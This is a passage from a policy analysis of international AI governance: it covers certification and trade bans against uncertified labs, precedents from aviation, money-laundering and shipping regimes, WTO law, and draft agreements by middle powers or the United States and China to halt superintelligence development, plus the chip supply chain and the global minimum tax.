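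Even if Larkspur met all the IAIO's technical standards, it could not be certified, because only countries can hold certificates. It can lobby its government to seek one, as American chemical companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but whether it does depends on what the standards would cost it. If testing and reporting cost $1 billion a year, Larkspur would be $4 billion better off with its country certified. If the standards also delayed its next models and the total cost was $6 billion, it would rather lose its foreign customers.

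Larkspur may still be able to sell to member states if its government stays out. Trager and colleagues would have members ask where a company trained the AI in a product, so Larkspur could train its export model in a member state's data centre and submit to that state's licensing. This would bring part of its work under the rules, which might be the most useful thing the scheme could achieve with a superpower that refuses to join. But the home government could forbid Larkspur to send its methods abroad, and the lab could still train a less restricted model at home.

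The effect of withholding chips depends on which superpower is outside. A Chinese Larkspur would lose any foreign chips it could still buy legally. However, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, since the current controls also depend on other considerations. China could adopt all the standards and still not get the chips, so it has much less reason to adopt them. An American Larkspur would have little to fear, because American companies are the chip industry's main customers.

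### What aviation ratings changed

Trager and colleagues borrow their design from aviation, banking and shipping, where governments already judge one another's regulation. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects but that those enforced through trade or finance did better.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well each state oversees aviation safety and publishes the results. The penalties come from countries with large aviation markets, above all the United States. The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rates foreign countries against ICAO's standards, not its own, under its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. It rates eight elements of oversight, such as a country's aviation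 law, its inspectors' training and how it resolves safety problems. When a foreign airline applies for a permit to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA to evaluate the aviation authority in the airline's home country. A well-run airline from a badly regulated country is in the same position as Larkspur.

The penalty is milder than a ban. The FAA moved Malaysia to Category 2, the failing grade, after a 2019 assessment, and Malaysian airlines could keep their existing American services but not add new ones. After Mexico's downgrade, Skift (2023) reported that the Mexican airline Volaris had several new routes on hold while foreign airlines took market share from Mexican ones. Mexico revised its aviation standards and went through a series of FAA audits, and a source at its aviation authority said the latest had found only three low-level concerns. The FAA's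 April 2025 list had both countries back in Category 1. It also had Bangladesh and a group of six Caribbean states in Category 2, so the pressure had not worked on every country.

This is good evidence that a large market can make foreign governments improve their regulation, but it provides little evidence about non-members, because almost every country already belongs to ICAO. Trager and colleagues also point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft became much safer over those 75 years, so it is hard to know how much ICAO contributed.

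An AI organisation could copy the milder penalty by refusing only new foreign models and letting customers keep the ones they already use. Members' companies would not suddenly lose access, but the pressure on the lab would still build quickly, because AI models go out of date much faster than air routes.

### Money-laundering lists and port inspections

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, has dealt more with non-members. It assesses countries against 40 recommendations and uses 11 outcomes to judge whether their laws work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey" or "black" list. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), many states that are not full members adopt FATF standards because they think it is in their interest.

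Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures that put the share of countries complying with its recommendations at 36% in 2012 and 76% in 2022, a big change for a body that cannot fine anyone. The figures do not separate the effect of the lists from other reasons for complying, and Trager and colleagues caution that money laundering itself is hard to measure. Countries may have passed the right laws without stopping much of it.

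The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits its member states, and ports enforce its rules. Several of its conventions, including the main one on pollution from ships, require ports to give ships from non-party states "no more favourable treatment" than members' ships. A shipowner therefore gains nothing by registering a ship in a country that never joined, since a port can still detain it or turn it away. The IMO calls the economic consequences for states that fall short of its key standards "serious and far reaching", but this does not show how many outsiders raised their standards because of them.

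Unlike port inspectors, who judge each ship, the IAIO would judge whole countries. If a superpower is determined to stay out, judging each company is probably better, because Larkspur could earn access through its own conduct. The EU's AI rules for foreign companies are closer to this approach. But Larkspur would be harder to inspect than a ship in port, because its model may run entirely on computers in its home country. Members could require Larkspur to provide a copy for testing, which would show how the model behaves but not how Larkspur trained it or how well Larkspur guards it against theft.

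### Rewards for signing

A closed market could be combined with rewards for states that accept the standards. Ho and colleagues suggest that these states could get access to AI technology or computing resources, along with money and technical help to implement the standards. The technology might come from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced models and distribute them. One of their examples is Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries.

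Ho and colleagues call this use of the Collaborative speculative and see two difficulties with it. First, access alone does little for a country that lacks the infrastructure, skills and local businesses to use AI. Second, the most capable models are general-purpose, so a model worth sharing may also be dangerous if it spreads.

Scholefield and colleagues found three kinds of incentive in the treaty proposals they reviewed: joint research, shared benefits and access to trade. Shared benefits appeal mainly to states far from the frontier. They may also appeal to leading states that want more customers abroad, according to research cited in the review.

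The effect on a superpower that already has the best models would be mostly indirect. Each country that joins to get the benefits also closes its market to the uncertified, which adds to the pressure on labs like Larkspur. If enough countries joined to raise Larkspur's potential loss from $5 billion to $7 billion, it would accept standards that cost it $6 billion, which it would otherwise have resisted.

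However, members would have little to share if both superpowers stayed outside. The organisation would have to offer the middle powers' weaker models or buy access from the labs it was trying to shut out. A poor country that already has cheap access to American or Chinese models would lose it by signing, so it might reasonably refuse.

### If the largest markets are outside

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, argues that the IAIO could start from a very partial consensus, "perhaps beginning with just a few major players". Those states would commit themselves to the trade bans, which would give others a reason to join. The paper offers this in reply to the objection that certification works only if the largest markets and suppliers take part.

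This is a fair answer if the United States is one of the few, but it helps much less if the United States and China are the states that refuse. In the full proposal, Trager and colleagues say certification would become extremely desirable if most large markets adopted the import rules. Scholefield and colleagues expect a powerful incentive for other states if the United States and China adopted such an agreement.

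The precedents have the same limitation. The aviation ratings belong to an American agency, and the G7 formed the FATF after the French and American governments decided to support it. These cases show that large economies can change how smaller ones regulate, but an organisation of middle powers would be trying to change how larger economies regulate.

The EU, Japan, Canada and other middle powers together might still be too valuable a market for Larkspur to give up. But closing it would hurt the middle powers more than downgrading Mexico hurt the United States. When Mexican airlines could not expand, other airlines carried the passengers. The best American and Chinese models would be harder to replace, and a superpower might retaliate.

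Starting without the superpowers could also make it harder to bring them in later. Ho and colleagues warn that clubs of like-minded countries carry this risk, although such clubs make decisions more easily. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving places on the board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. If the founders wrote that into the rules, a superpower that joined later would be guaranteed a seat, though it would still have to accept standards that others had written.

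### Whether the bans would survive trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate between trading partners, not to treat imports worse than domestic products, and generally not to ban imports or exports of goods. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, by Shang and Du, explains that restrictions on AI could break all three promises on their face. The restrictions' legality would therefore depend mostly on the exceptions to WTO rules.

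Whether AI is a good or a service also matters, and *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, describes this question as unresolved. If AI is a service, a state has to open its market and treat foreign suppliers equally only where it has specifically committed to do so. Some people argue that trade law does not apply to AI at all, but Chander (2021) rejects this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*.

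Trager and colleagues are fairly confident that the bans would be legal. The treaties allow measures necessary to protect life and health, and favour technical rules based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply. To decide whether a ban is necessary, a WTO panel would consider how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass this test if they effectively reduced the risks.

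The ban looks weakest on the question of alternatives, because Larkspur's government could argue that members should simply test Larkspur's model. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles, partly because the ban excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. An AI ban that excluded a lab meeting every standard would be open to much the same complaint. Members could answer it by letting individual labs prove that they comply, but this would somewhat reduce the pressure on the labs' governments.

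States can also invoke public morals, which WTO panels let each state define largely by its own values. Shang and Du think this could justify sanctions on AI that threatens fundamental rights or national security. Morgandi (2022), in *WTO Law Aspects of Import Prohibitions on Products and Services*, makes a similar case for banning the products of forced labour, provided that the ban is no more restrictive or discriminatory than necessary. Like certification, such a ban depends on how a product was made rather than what it contains. But 179 states have ratified the 1930 convention against forced labour, and an AI standard that both main producers rejected would have much less international support.

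The national security exception gives governments more freedom, but only in certain situations. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on goods in transit, a WTO panel held that a state may decide in good faith what its essential security interests are, but that the panel decides whether there was a war or other "emergency in international relations". Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count. Shang and Du believe that sanctions over spying or serious rights abuses could qualify. A permanent safety rule that applied to every uncertified country, friendly or not, would fit the exception much less well.

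### Models that anyone can download

Some labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone in a member state can download the model and run it without buying anything from the lab. Trager and colleagues recognise that trained models are easy to copy and take far less computing to run than to create. Closing the market to an open-weight model therefore has little effect on its users and does little harm to the lab, which earned nothing from those downloads.

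Members could still control some uses. Data centres could refuse to host uncertified models, and under the proposed licences they would have to report customers who used frontier models for high-risk purposes. Members could also require companies that sell AI products to document which model each product uses. The Forest Stewardship Council similarly traces timber from one certified company to the next, because certified and uncertified wood look the same. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for marking digital files and showing whether anyone has tampered with them. These would help with companies that want to comply, but would do little about someone who removes the marks, modifies the model and runs it on private machines.

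Open weights would also weaken the legal case for the bans, since a WTO panel would ask how much the bans contribute to safety. A member would struggle to defend a ban on Larkspur's paid service if its own citizens could download an equally dangerous model for free.

Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China, share an interest in keeping smaller actors from threatening them with openly released models. The two governments might therefore agree to restrict the release of the weights of the most dangerous models, even if neither would let the IAIO judge how it regulates its labs.

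## Coalitions that penalise AI development by non-members

Trager and colleagues would let labs go on building more capable models as long as their governments enforced common standards. Two draft agreements from late 2025 would instead stop everyone, members or not, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until people know how to build it safely. Besides closing their markets, members would try to keep outsiders from developing such systems, using force as a last resort. One agreement would start with middle powers as members and no superpower, the other with the United States and China.

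### A coalition of middle powers

The argument for starting without a superpower comes from *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper by the group behind the middle-power draft. The paper argues that once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so their lead can only grow. Eventually the leader has a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome every other state.

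A middle power has little hope of winning such a race and cannot make a superpower stop on its own. It could side with one superpower and hope that its patron wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war with its rival. Even then, the middle power could do nothing if the winner later ignored its sovereignty.

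The draft agreement would let middle powers jointly pressure the superpowers to join a verification system, in which inspectors check that no country is working towards superintelligence. It does not include a design for this system and suggests borrowing the one in the other draft.

From the start, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member went on to more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off from their economies. They would agree beforehand which research triggers each penalty. They would impose penalties together, so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group rather than on the first member to act.

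As a last step, members would use force. They would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack. A superpower that had never signed could treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war. The drafters think middle powers would have a good chance of deterring a superpower if they had time to prepare militarily, but it is hard to imagine Canada or Japan bombing a data centre in the United States.

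### Who could meet the 20% trigger

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The drafters think this threshold is high enough to put real pressure on a superpower, but low enough to reach without a superpower joining. A state could sign early without immediately antagonising Washington or Beijing, because penalties would not start until the coalition was big enough to make them effective.

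The table uses approximate figures for 2025, when world GDP was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates and world population about 8.2 billion. A coalition would need roughly $23 trillion of GDP and 1.65 billion people.

| Signatories | World GDP | World population | Trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan | 22% | 7% | No |
| EU, Japan, UK, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
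| The same six with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU, India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| India, Japan, UK, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 16% | 22% | No |
| The same six with Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia | 20% | 29% | Only just |

The rich middle powers have more than enough GDP but fewer than half the people they need. Adding India would be enough to make up the shortfall, since it has about 18% of the world's population. About five billion people live outside India, China and the United States, so a coalition without India would need countries with a third of those people. The EU is almost as important for the GDP test as India is for the population test. Without the EU, the coalition would need half the GDP outside the EU, China and the United States.

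The EU and India together are the simplest coalition that qualifies. They also qualify when GDP is measured by purchasing power, which lowers the EU's share to about 14% and raises India's to about 8%. But India joined the Montreal Protocol only once it had a fund, and the middle-power agreement relies mainly on penalties, so India may well ask for more than the draft offers.

### The predicted tipping point

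Even a coalition that met the trigger would represent only a fifth of the world economy. The drafters expect it to grow, because each new member adds to what outsiders lose. They predict that the superpowers' rivalry would eventually help the coalition grow. If China joined, the United States would also lose access to its market and factories, which would do serious damage, and the United States could do the same to China. The last one outside would face economic isolation from the rest of the world.

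A simple example shows what must be true for this prediction to hold. Suppose a superpower values winning the race at 2, a halt by everyone at 1, and losing the race at 0. It also values a disaster in which humans lose control of the AI at 0. While both superpowers race, the coalition is too weak to stop either.

Suppose the trailing superpower has a 25% chance of winning safely. If winning is worth 2 to it, racing is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If it joins, it gives up its own chance of winning and depends on the enlarged coalition to stop its rival. Joining is therefore worth more than 0.5 only if it thinks the coalition is more likely than not to succeed.

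The leader, by contrast, has a 55% chance of winning safely, which makes racing worth 1.1 to it, more than the halt. It would therefore not join first even if it were certain that everybody else would stop. If it came to believe that half of its apparent wins would end in a loss of control, racing would be worth only 0.55 and it might join.

Now suppose the trailing superpower has joined. The leader has no rival left, so it wins unless the coalition stops it. If the coalition has a 60% chance of doing that, and the leader sees no danger of losing control of its AI, carrying on is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the leader does better to join. If the coalition's chance is only 40%, carrying on is worth 1.2, and economic isolation would have to reduce that by more than 0.2 to make joining the better choice. When a rival joins, the last holdout therefore has more reason to join, because the penalties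 are heavier, but also more reason to carry on, because it no longer has a competitor.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes from a formal model of competing superpowers that a moratorium on superintelligence is not necessarily against a state's self-interest. This supports the idea that a tipping point could exist, but does not show that a group of middle powers could bring one about. In the example, the superpower that is behind joins first. If China were that superpower, the EU and Japan would be allied with it in an embargo of the United States, which guarantees much of their defence.

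### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start with the two superpowers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, and expect a coalition that includes both superpowers to attract nearly every other state.

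Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues' example would require a licence. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Members would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so hobbyists could mostly carry on. Members would also prohibit research into better training methods and better AI chips, because either would let people build dangerous models with less hardware.

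The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, of which they would at first be the only members. Each could veto any decision, and only the Council could amend the treaty. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in person each training run above the lower limit, wherever in the coalition it took place. If France signed, either the United States or China could stop a French lab from training a medium-sized model.

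An earlier MIRI plan divided power more evenly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and a conference in which every state has one vote elects the other ten. The later version gives smaller states less say in exchange for quicker decisions and a better chance of satisfying the two governments that matter most. Only Council members pay for its regular budget, so the smaller states don't have to contribute.

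### What outsiders are offered and refused

States that stay outside create problems for members even if they never come close to building superintelligence. MIRI points out that members have to pay to monitor them, and that a dishonest member could move forbidden research to their territory. Researchers might emigrate there to continue their work. Companies in member states would face competitors with no safety costs and might lobby their governments against joining.

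Scher and colleagues therefore offer states reasons to join. Members may own AI chips and buy more with a presumption of approval. They may also keep running existing models and use the coalition's supervised clusters for beneficial work such as medical research. Poorer members would get technical assistance, and richer members would share their costs. MIRI expects the founders to do most of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive, so a small country joining later would face a much lighter burden.

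This offer matters more to a country with few chips than to a superpower, but under this draft the superpowers are already members. Members can buy chipmaking equipment only if the United States and China both agree, because Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. This restriction makes membership less attractive to governments that hope to gain technological independence from it.

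Non-members would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines for making them. The draft also restricts selling them other advanced chips, defined broadly enough to include those in most phones and laptops. MIRI adds bans on importing non-members' AI services and limits on supplying the raw materials their AI industries need.

The coalition would bar members' citizens and companies from helping non-members with prohibited research. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing as well as laboratory work, and MIRI wants it to apply to members' citizens abroad. A French researcher who moved to a non-member state and worked on more efficient training methods could face arrest, whereas the Montreal Protocol had no such penalties for individual chemists. To make such moves less tempting, the coalition would pay for former AI developers to do safer research.

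By default, a company in a non-member state could still rent chips in a member state over the internet, because inspectors would monitor those chips like any others. Scher and colleagues say that members could end this access if necessary. Allowing it may be wise, since a lab that rents monitored chips has less reason to build its own.

The safety of offering supervised compute as a reward for joining depends on how capable existing models are. Scher and colleagues wrote their rules in 2025, assuming that the danger came from training new models, which inspectors can detect fairly easily, and not from running old ones. They warn that if a model can do a substantial share of AI research by itself, inspectors must also check what people use it for, and nobody yet knows how hard that would be. Offering supervised compute would then be much riskier.

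### Force, vetoes and withdrawal

Under the US-China agreement, members would only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those that enforce the ban against outsiders, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Any single member with credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Except in an emergency, it would first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

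In the middle-power agreement, by contrast, all members act together on a schedule, which gives small states more protection. The US-China draft allows faster action by a state strong enough to act alone, which in practice means one of the superpowers.

The rule also fills a gap in the Council's powers. Since the Council acts by consensus, the American or Chinese government could block an inspection of a suspected site in its own country. The only remaining check on either superpower would be its rival's willingness to sanction or attack it. The two countries are in roughly that situation today, although under the agreement each would know far more about what the other was doing.

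A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory, under supervision, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for the dismantling requirement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice and a statement of reasons.

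This rule could work for a small country, because other members could enforce it. A superpower that had decided to race would be unlikely to spend its last year of membership destroying the chips it meant to use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to prevent and suggest stronger measures that members could add. The United States and China might install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or have chips made that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these measures would make leaving much harder, but a government would need considerable trust in the agreement to accept them.

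That trust does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither superpower was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they sketch a path that starts with a joint declaration, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. A newer and less demanding plan, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), is a verified slowdown between the United States and China. It would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, while several companies in several countries continued to make progress slowly.

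### Pressure on one member at a time

The middle-power agreement does not need the superpowers' consent, so it has to survive their opposition. Spreading retaliation across all members helps only if the superpower retaliates against all of them. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* notes that Washington has more leverage in bilateral talks than against a united bloc. Washington could offer one government cheaper access to AI, threaten another with tariffs, and leave the rest alone.

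The trigger, 20% of the world's population, makes it easier for Washington to break up a coalition. If the coalition were the EU and India, Washington would need to win over only India, because the remaining members would have less than 6% of the world's population. The ten-country coalition without India would fall below 20% if it lost Brazil, Pakistan or Nigeria. Members could agree that the agreement, once started, would continue even if they fell below the threshold, but a state that joined because India was a member might still leave if India did.

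The drafters concede that American pressure is a serious problem that their first version does not address. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. If American pressure does a member 4 units of harm a year for as long as it stays, the coalition can keep that member by making it more harmful to leave. But a government deciding whether to sign can see that joining will do it at least 4 units of harm a year, whether it later stays or leaves. Unless staying out already does it about as much harm, it would be safer never to join.

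The drafters' better answer is that governments have to be truly worried about superintelligence. If a country's leaders believe that even the best outcome would leave it at the mercy of an all-powerful United States, Washington can offer them little. This seems right, but it means that the agreement depends more on persuading people than on how its penalties are designed.

So far middle powers have mostly worried about other things. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called at Davos for them to unite on security, trade and global problems, according to an IP Quarterly article sceptical of their chances. Elbridge Colby, a senior official at the US Defense Department, responded to the wider debate by saying that these countries have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* Colby is not a neutral observer, since his government would benefit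 if they stayed apart. Chatham House describes a scenario, similar to the Vassal's Wager, in which middle powers commit fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access and security.

Members would also have to do without the best AI while the embargo lasted, and they could not quickly build their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* estimates that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match that spending.

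### Who controls the chip supply

If middle powers cannot outspend the superpowers, their best way to put pressure on them is through the supply of AI hardware. MIRI and Scher et al. describe a supply chain in which a few companies control each step. The last column is a rough judgement of how quickly cutting off that supply would affect American labs.

| Step | Who controls it | Effect of a cut-off |
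|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | None, since the designer is American |
| Making the processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of the most advanced ones | Severe within months, once stocks run out |
| Making the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only producer | Slow, since machines already in factories keep working |
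| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Serious within months, although Micron could supply part of the demand |

A coalition of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore do more damage to American AI than a coalition with ten times their population. Yet the trigger depends only on population and GDP. India, Britain and an EU without the Netherlands would meet it, with about 24% of both world GDP and world population, but would control none of the steps in the table. Adding a third condition, such as the membership of at least two chip-supplying states, would serve the plan's purpose better.

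Taiwan has the most leverage but is probably the least free to use it. It relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, and it might be unable to sign the coalition's agreement because most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. That would suit an agreement that the United States supports, but it would not help a coalition that wants TSMC to stop supplying Nvidia.

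The other suppliers depend on the United States as well. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Taiwan's chipmakers need foreign equipment, software, materials and customers, while the United States needs Asian factories, memory and packaging. Each side could stop the other's production. If the suppliers cut off the United States, they would immediately lose their main customers. The United States would in time build up its own stocks and suppliers, so the coalition could not expect a second cutoff to work.

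The US-China draft mostly avoids this problem. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. But this leverage works only on the remaining states, not on the United States and China, which have most of the chips. If China refused to join, it could fall back on its own weaker chip industry.

Forethought proposes that the middle powers use their position in the supply chain differently. They would keep sending chips and equipment to the United States and in return demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell to China instead. They might even insist on a way to destroy American data centres if the United States later cut off their access.

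This would speed up the race that the middle-power agreement is supposed to stop. But it would appeal to a government that worries more about falling behind than about extinction, because it brings better AI now and needs no alliance with India. The coalition would also lose the leverage of each supplier that made such a deal, since the Netherlands, for example, cannot threaten to stop deliveries to American customers if it has guaranteed them.

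### When a decisive lead is near

A superpower that expects superintelligence in twenty years has a lot to lose from an embargo, but one that expects it in two may accept almost any temporary harm for a chance of permanent dominance. The middle-power drafters acknowledge that even complete economic isolation may fail at that stage. In the earlier example, the leader with a 55% chance of winning already preferred racing over a guaranteed halt, and its chance of winning rises as it gets closer to superintelligence.

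Chip controls are particularly slow to take effect. A superpower cut off from new chips keeps the ones it already has, which typically last a few years. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a lab with no new chips could after two years train a model that would have needed nine times as much hardware when the embargo began. An early embargo would probably still slow the lab down a good deal, because labs now rely on more chips as well as better algorithms, but one that started only two years before the lab would otherwise reach its goal might make little difference.

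The coalition would also have to notice a breakthrough in time to respond. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that an American breakthrough would probably unfold over months or years, giving China time to see it and respond, unless a sudden algorithmic advance took everyone by surprise. Middle powers have fewer spies and satellites than China, and once they noticed a breakthrough, they would still have to agree that it had crossed a red line.

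IAPS also gives a reason to doubt that the lead would be decisive, since even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome an opponent's nuclear weapons. If leaders believed that, they would see less to gain from racing, and the penalties would remain effective for longer. Middle powers would also have less to fear from a superpower's victory, and so less reason to pay for an embargo.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the prize will always attract some powerful actors too strongly for threats to deter them, so the others must make it physically impossible for them to build superintelligence. It compares the task to the Second World War, when Churchill allied with a Soviet government he detested and American war spending passed 40% of GDP. The comparison assumes that at least one superpower is already fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and that the other has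 serious doubts about going ahead. Middle powers acting alone could not make it physically impossible for the United States or China to continue, so their plan has to work while a superpower still thinks it has more to lose than to gain.

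## When a superpower refuses and retaliates

Plans to penalise AI development by outsiders work only if members stay united when a superpower retaliates. Governments have recently faced this situation with the United States, which objected to a minimum tax on large companies, a carbon price for shipping and a licensing system for deep-sea mining. It won American companies an exemption from the tax, got the carbon price postponed for everyone, and is setting up its own licences for seabed mining.

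### A tax that other countries can collect

Governments designed the global minimum tax to stop countries from using very low taxes to attract large companies. More than 130 governments agreed on it in 2021 through the Inclusive Framework, a negotiating group run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The tax applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% on its profits in a country, governments may collect the difference, known as a top-up tax. Countries adopt the rules through their own laws rather than a treaty.

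The accounting firm RSM sets out the order in which countries may collect the top-up tax. The country where the group earned the profit has the first claim, if it has a domestic top-up tax. The home country of the group's parent company is next, under the "income inclusion rule". If neither collects, other countries where the group operates may do so under the "undertaxed profits rule". They divide the money in proportion to their shares of the group's employees and physical property, weighted equally.

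Suppose an American group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. That is ten percentage points below the 15% minimum, a shortfall of $100 million, ignoring a deduction the rules allow for wages and equipment. The low-tax country can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the countries that apply the undertaxed profits rule can, because the United States never adopted the income inclusion rule. If Germany has 60% of the group's employees in those countries and 40% of its property, it collects $50 million.

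A home state therefore cannot protect its companies by staying out. It only loses the revenue to other governments, which gives it a reason to adopt the rules. Most trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, whereas Germany makes money by enforcing this one.

The rule could even reach profits that a group earned at home. If tax credits for research pushed an American company's tax in the United States below 15%, Germany could claim part of the difference. A temporary exemption protecting such profits was due to run out in 2026. Many Republicans in Congress were outraged that foreign governments might tax American profits because Congress had chosen to tax them lightly.

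### The American exemption

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the tax deal had no force in the United States. In May the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that included Section 899, which targeted countries whose taxes Congress considered unfair to American companies, including any country that applied the undertaxed profits rule. Companies and investors from those countries would have paid extra American tax, rising by five percentage points a year to a maximum of 20.

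Section 899 never became law. In late June the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding with the rest of the G7 and asked Congress to remove the provision, which it did. On 28 June, about five weeks after the House vote, the G7 published a statement in which it supported a "side-by-side" system that would exempt American groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the stated reason was that existing American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

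On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed to the exemption that the G7 had already settled, which covers financial years from the start of 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *What a relief* notes that the United States is the only country to qualify so far, and that the European Commission confirmed a week later that the deal applies in EU law. Other countries may apply for the exemption, and members will reassess the arrangement by 2029, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

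Members gave up the rule they had designed for groups whose home state stayed out, at least for the home state that mattered most. In the example, Germany now collects nothing from the American group. The low-tax country can still collect its $100 million, because domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. *Pillar Two* (Danes, 2026) describes these taxes as the primary way for countries to protect their own tax bases. French and Japanese groups remain subject to all the original rules.

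The tax survived for everyone else, but it may be weaker than it looks. One reason for a low-tax country to adopt a domestic top-up tax was that another government would otherwise take the money. That is no longer true for American groups, so a country that hosts many of them has less reason to keep its tax.

The exemption resembles the Montreal Protocol's treatment of outsiders that complied with its limits, but members demanded less of the United States. Colombia had to show that it met the protocol's own rules. The American minimum tax on foreign profits differs from the global one in letting a company average its high-taxed and low-taxed profits across countries. Governments accepted it as good enough under threat of a new tax on their own companies.

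### A carbon price for ships

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft Net-Zero Framework to cut emissions from ships. The framework would amend the main treaty on pollution from ships. The relevant part of that treaty has 108 parties, with 97% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage (IMO, 2025). The rules would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide.

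Each ship would have to reduce the greenhouse gases it emits per unit of energy, including those from producing its fuel. Each year would have a base target and a stricter one. Owners would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the base target and $100 a tonne for those between the two targets (Schuler, 2025, *IMO Makes History with First Global Carbon Pricing Scheme for Shipping*). A ship with 2,000 tonnes above the base target and 3,000 tonnes between the two would owe $1.06 million. Its owner could pay less by using credits from ships that had beaten the stricter target. The charges would raise about $10 billion a year for a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

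A single government would find the design hard to escape, because ports already hold ships from non-party states to the treaty's standards. But the United States is a party to this part of the treaty, so it could oppose the proposal from inside.

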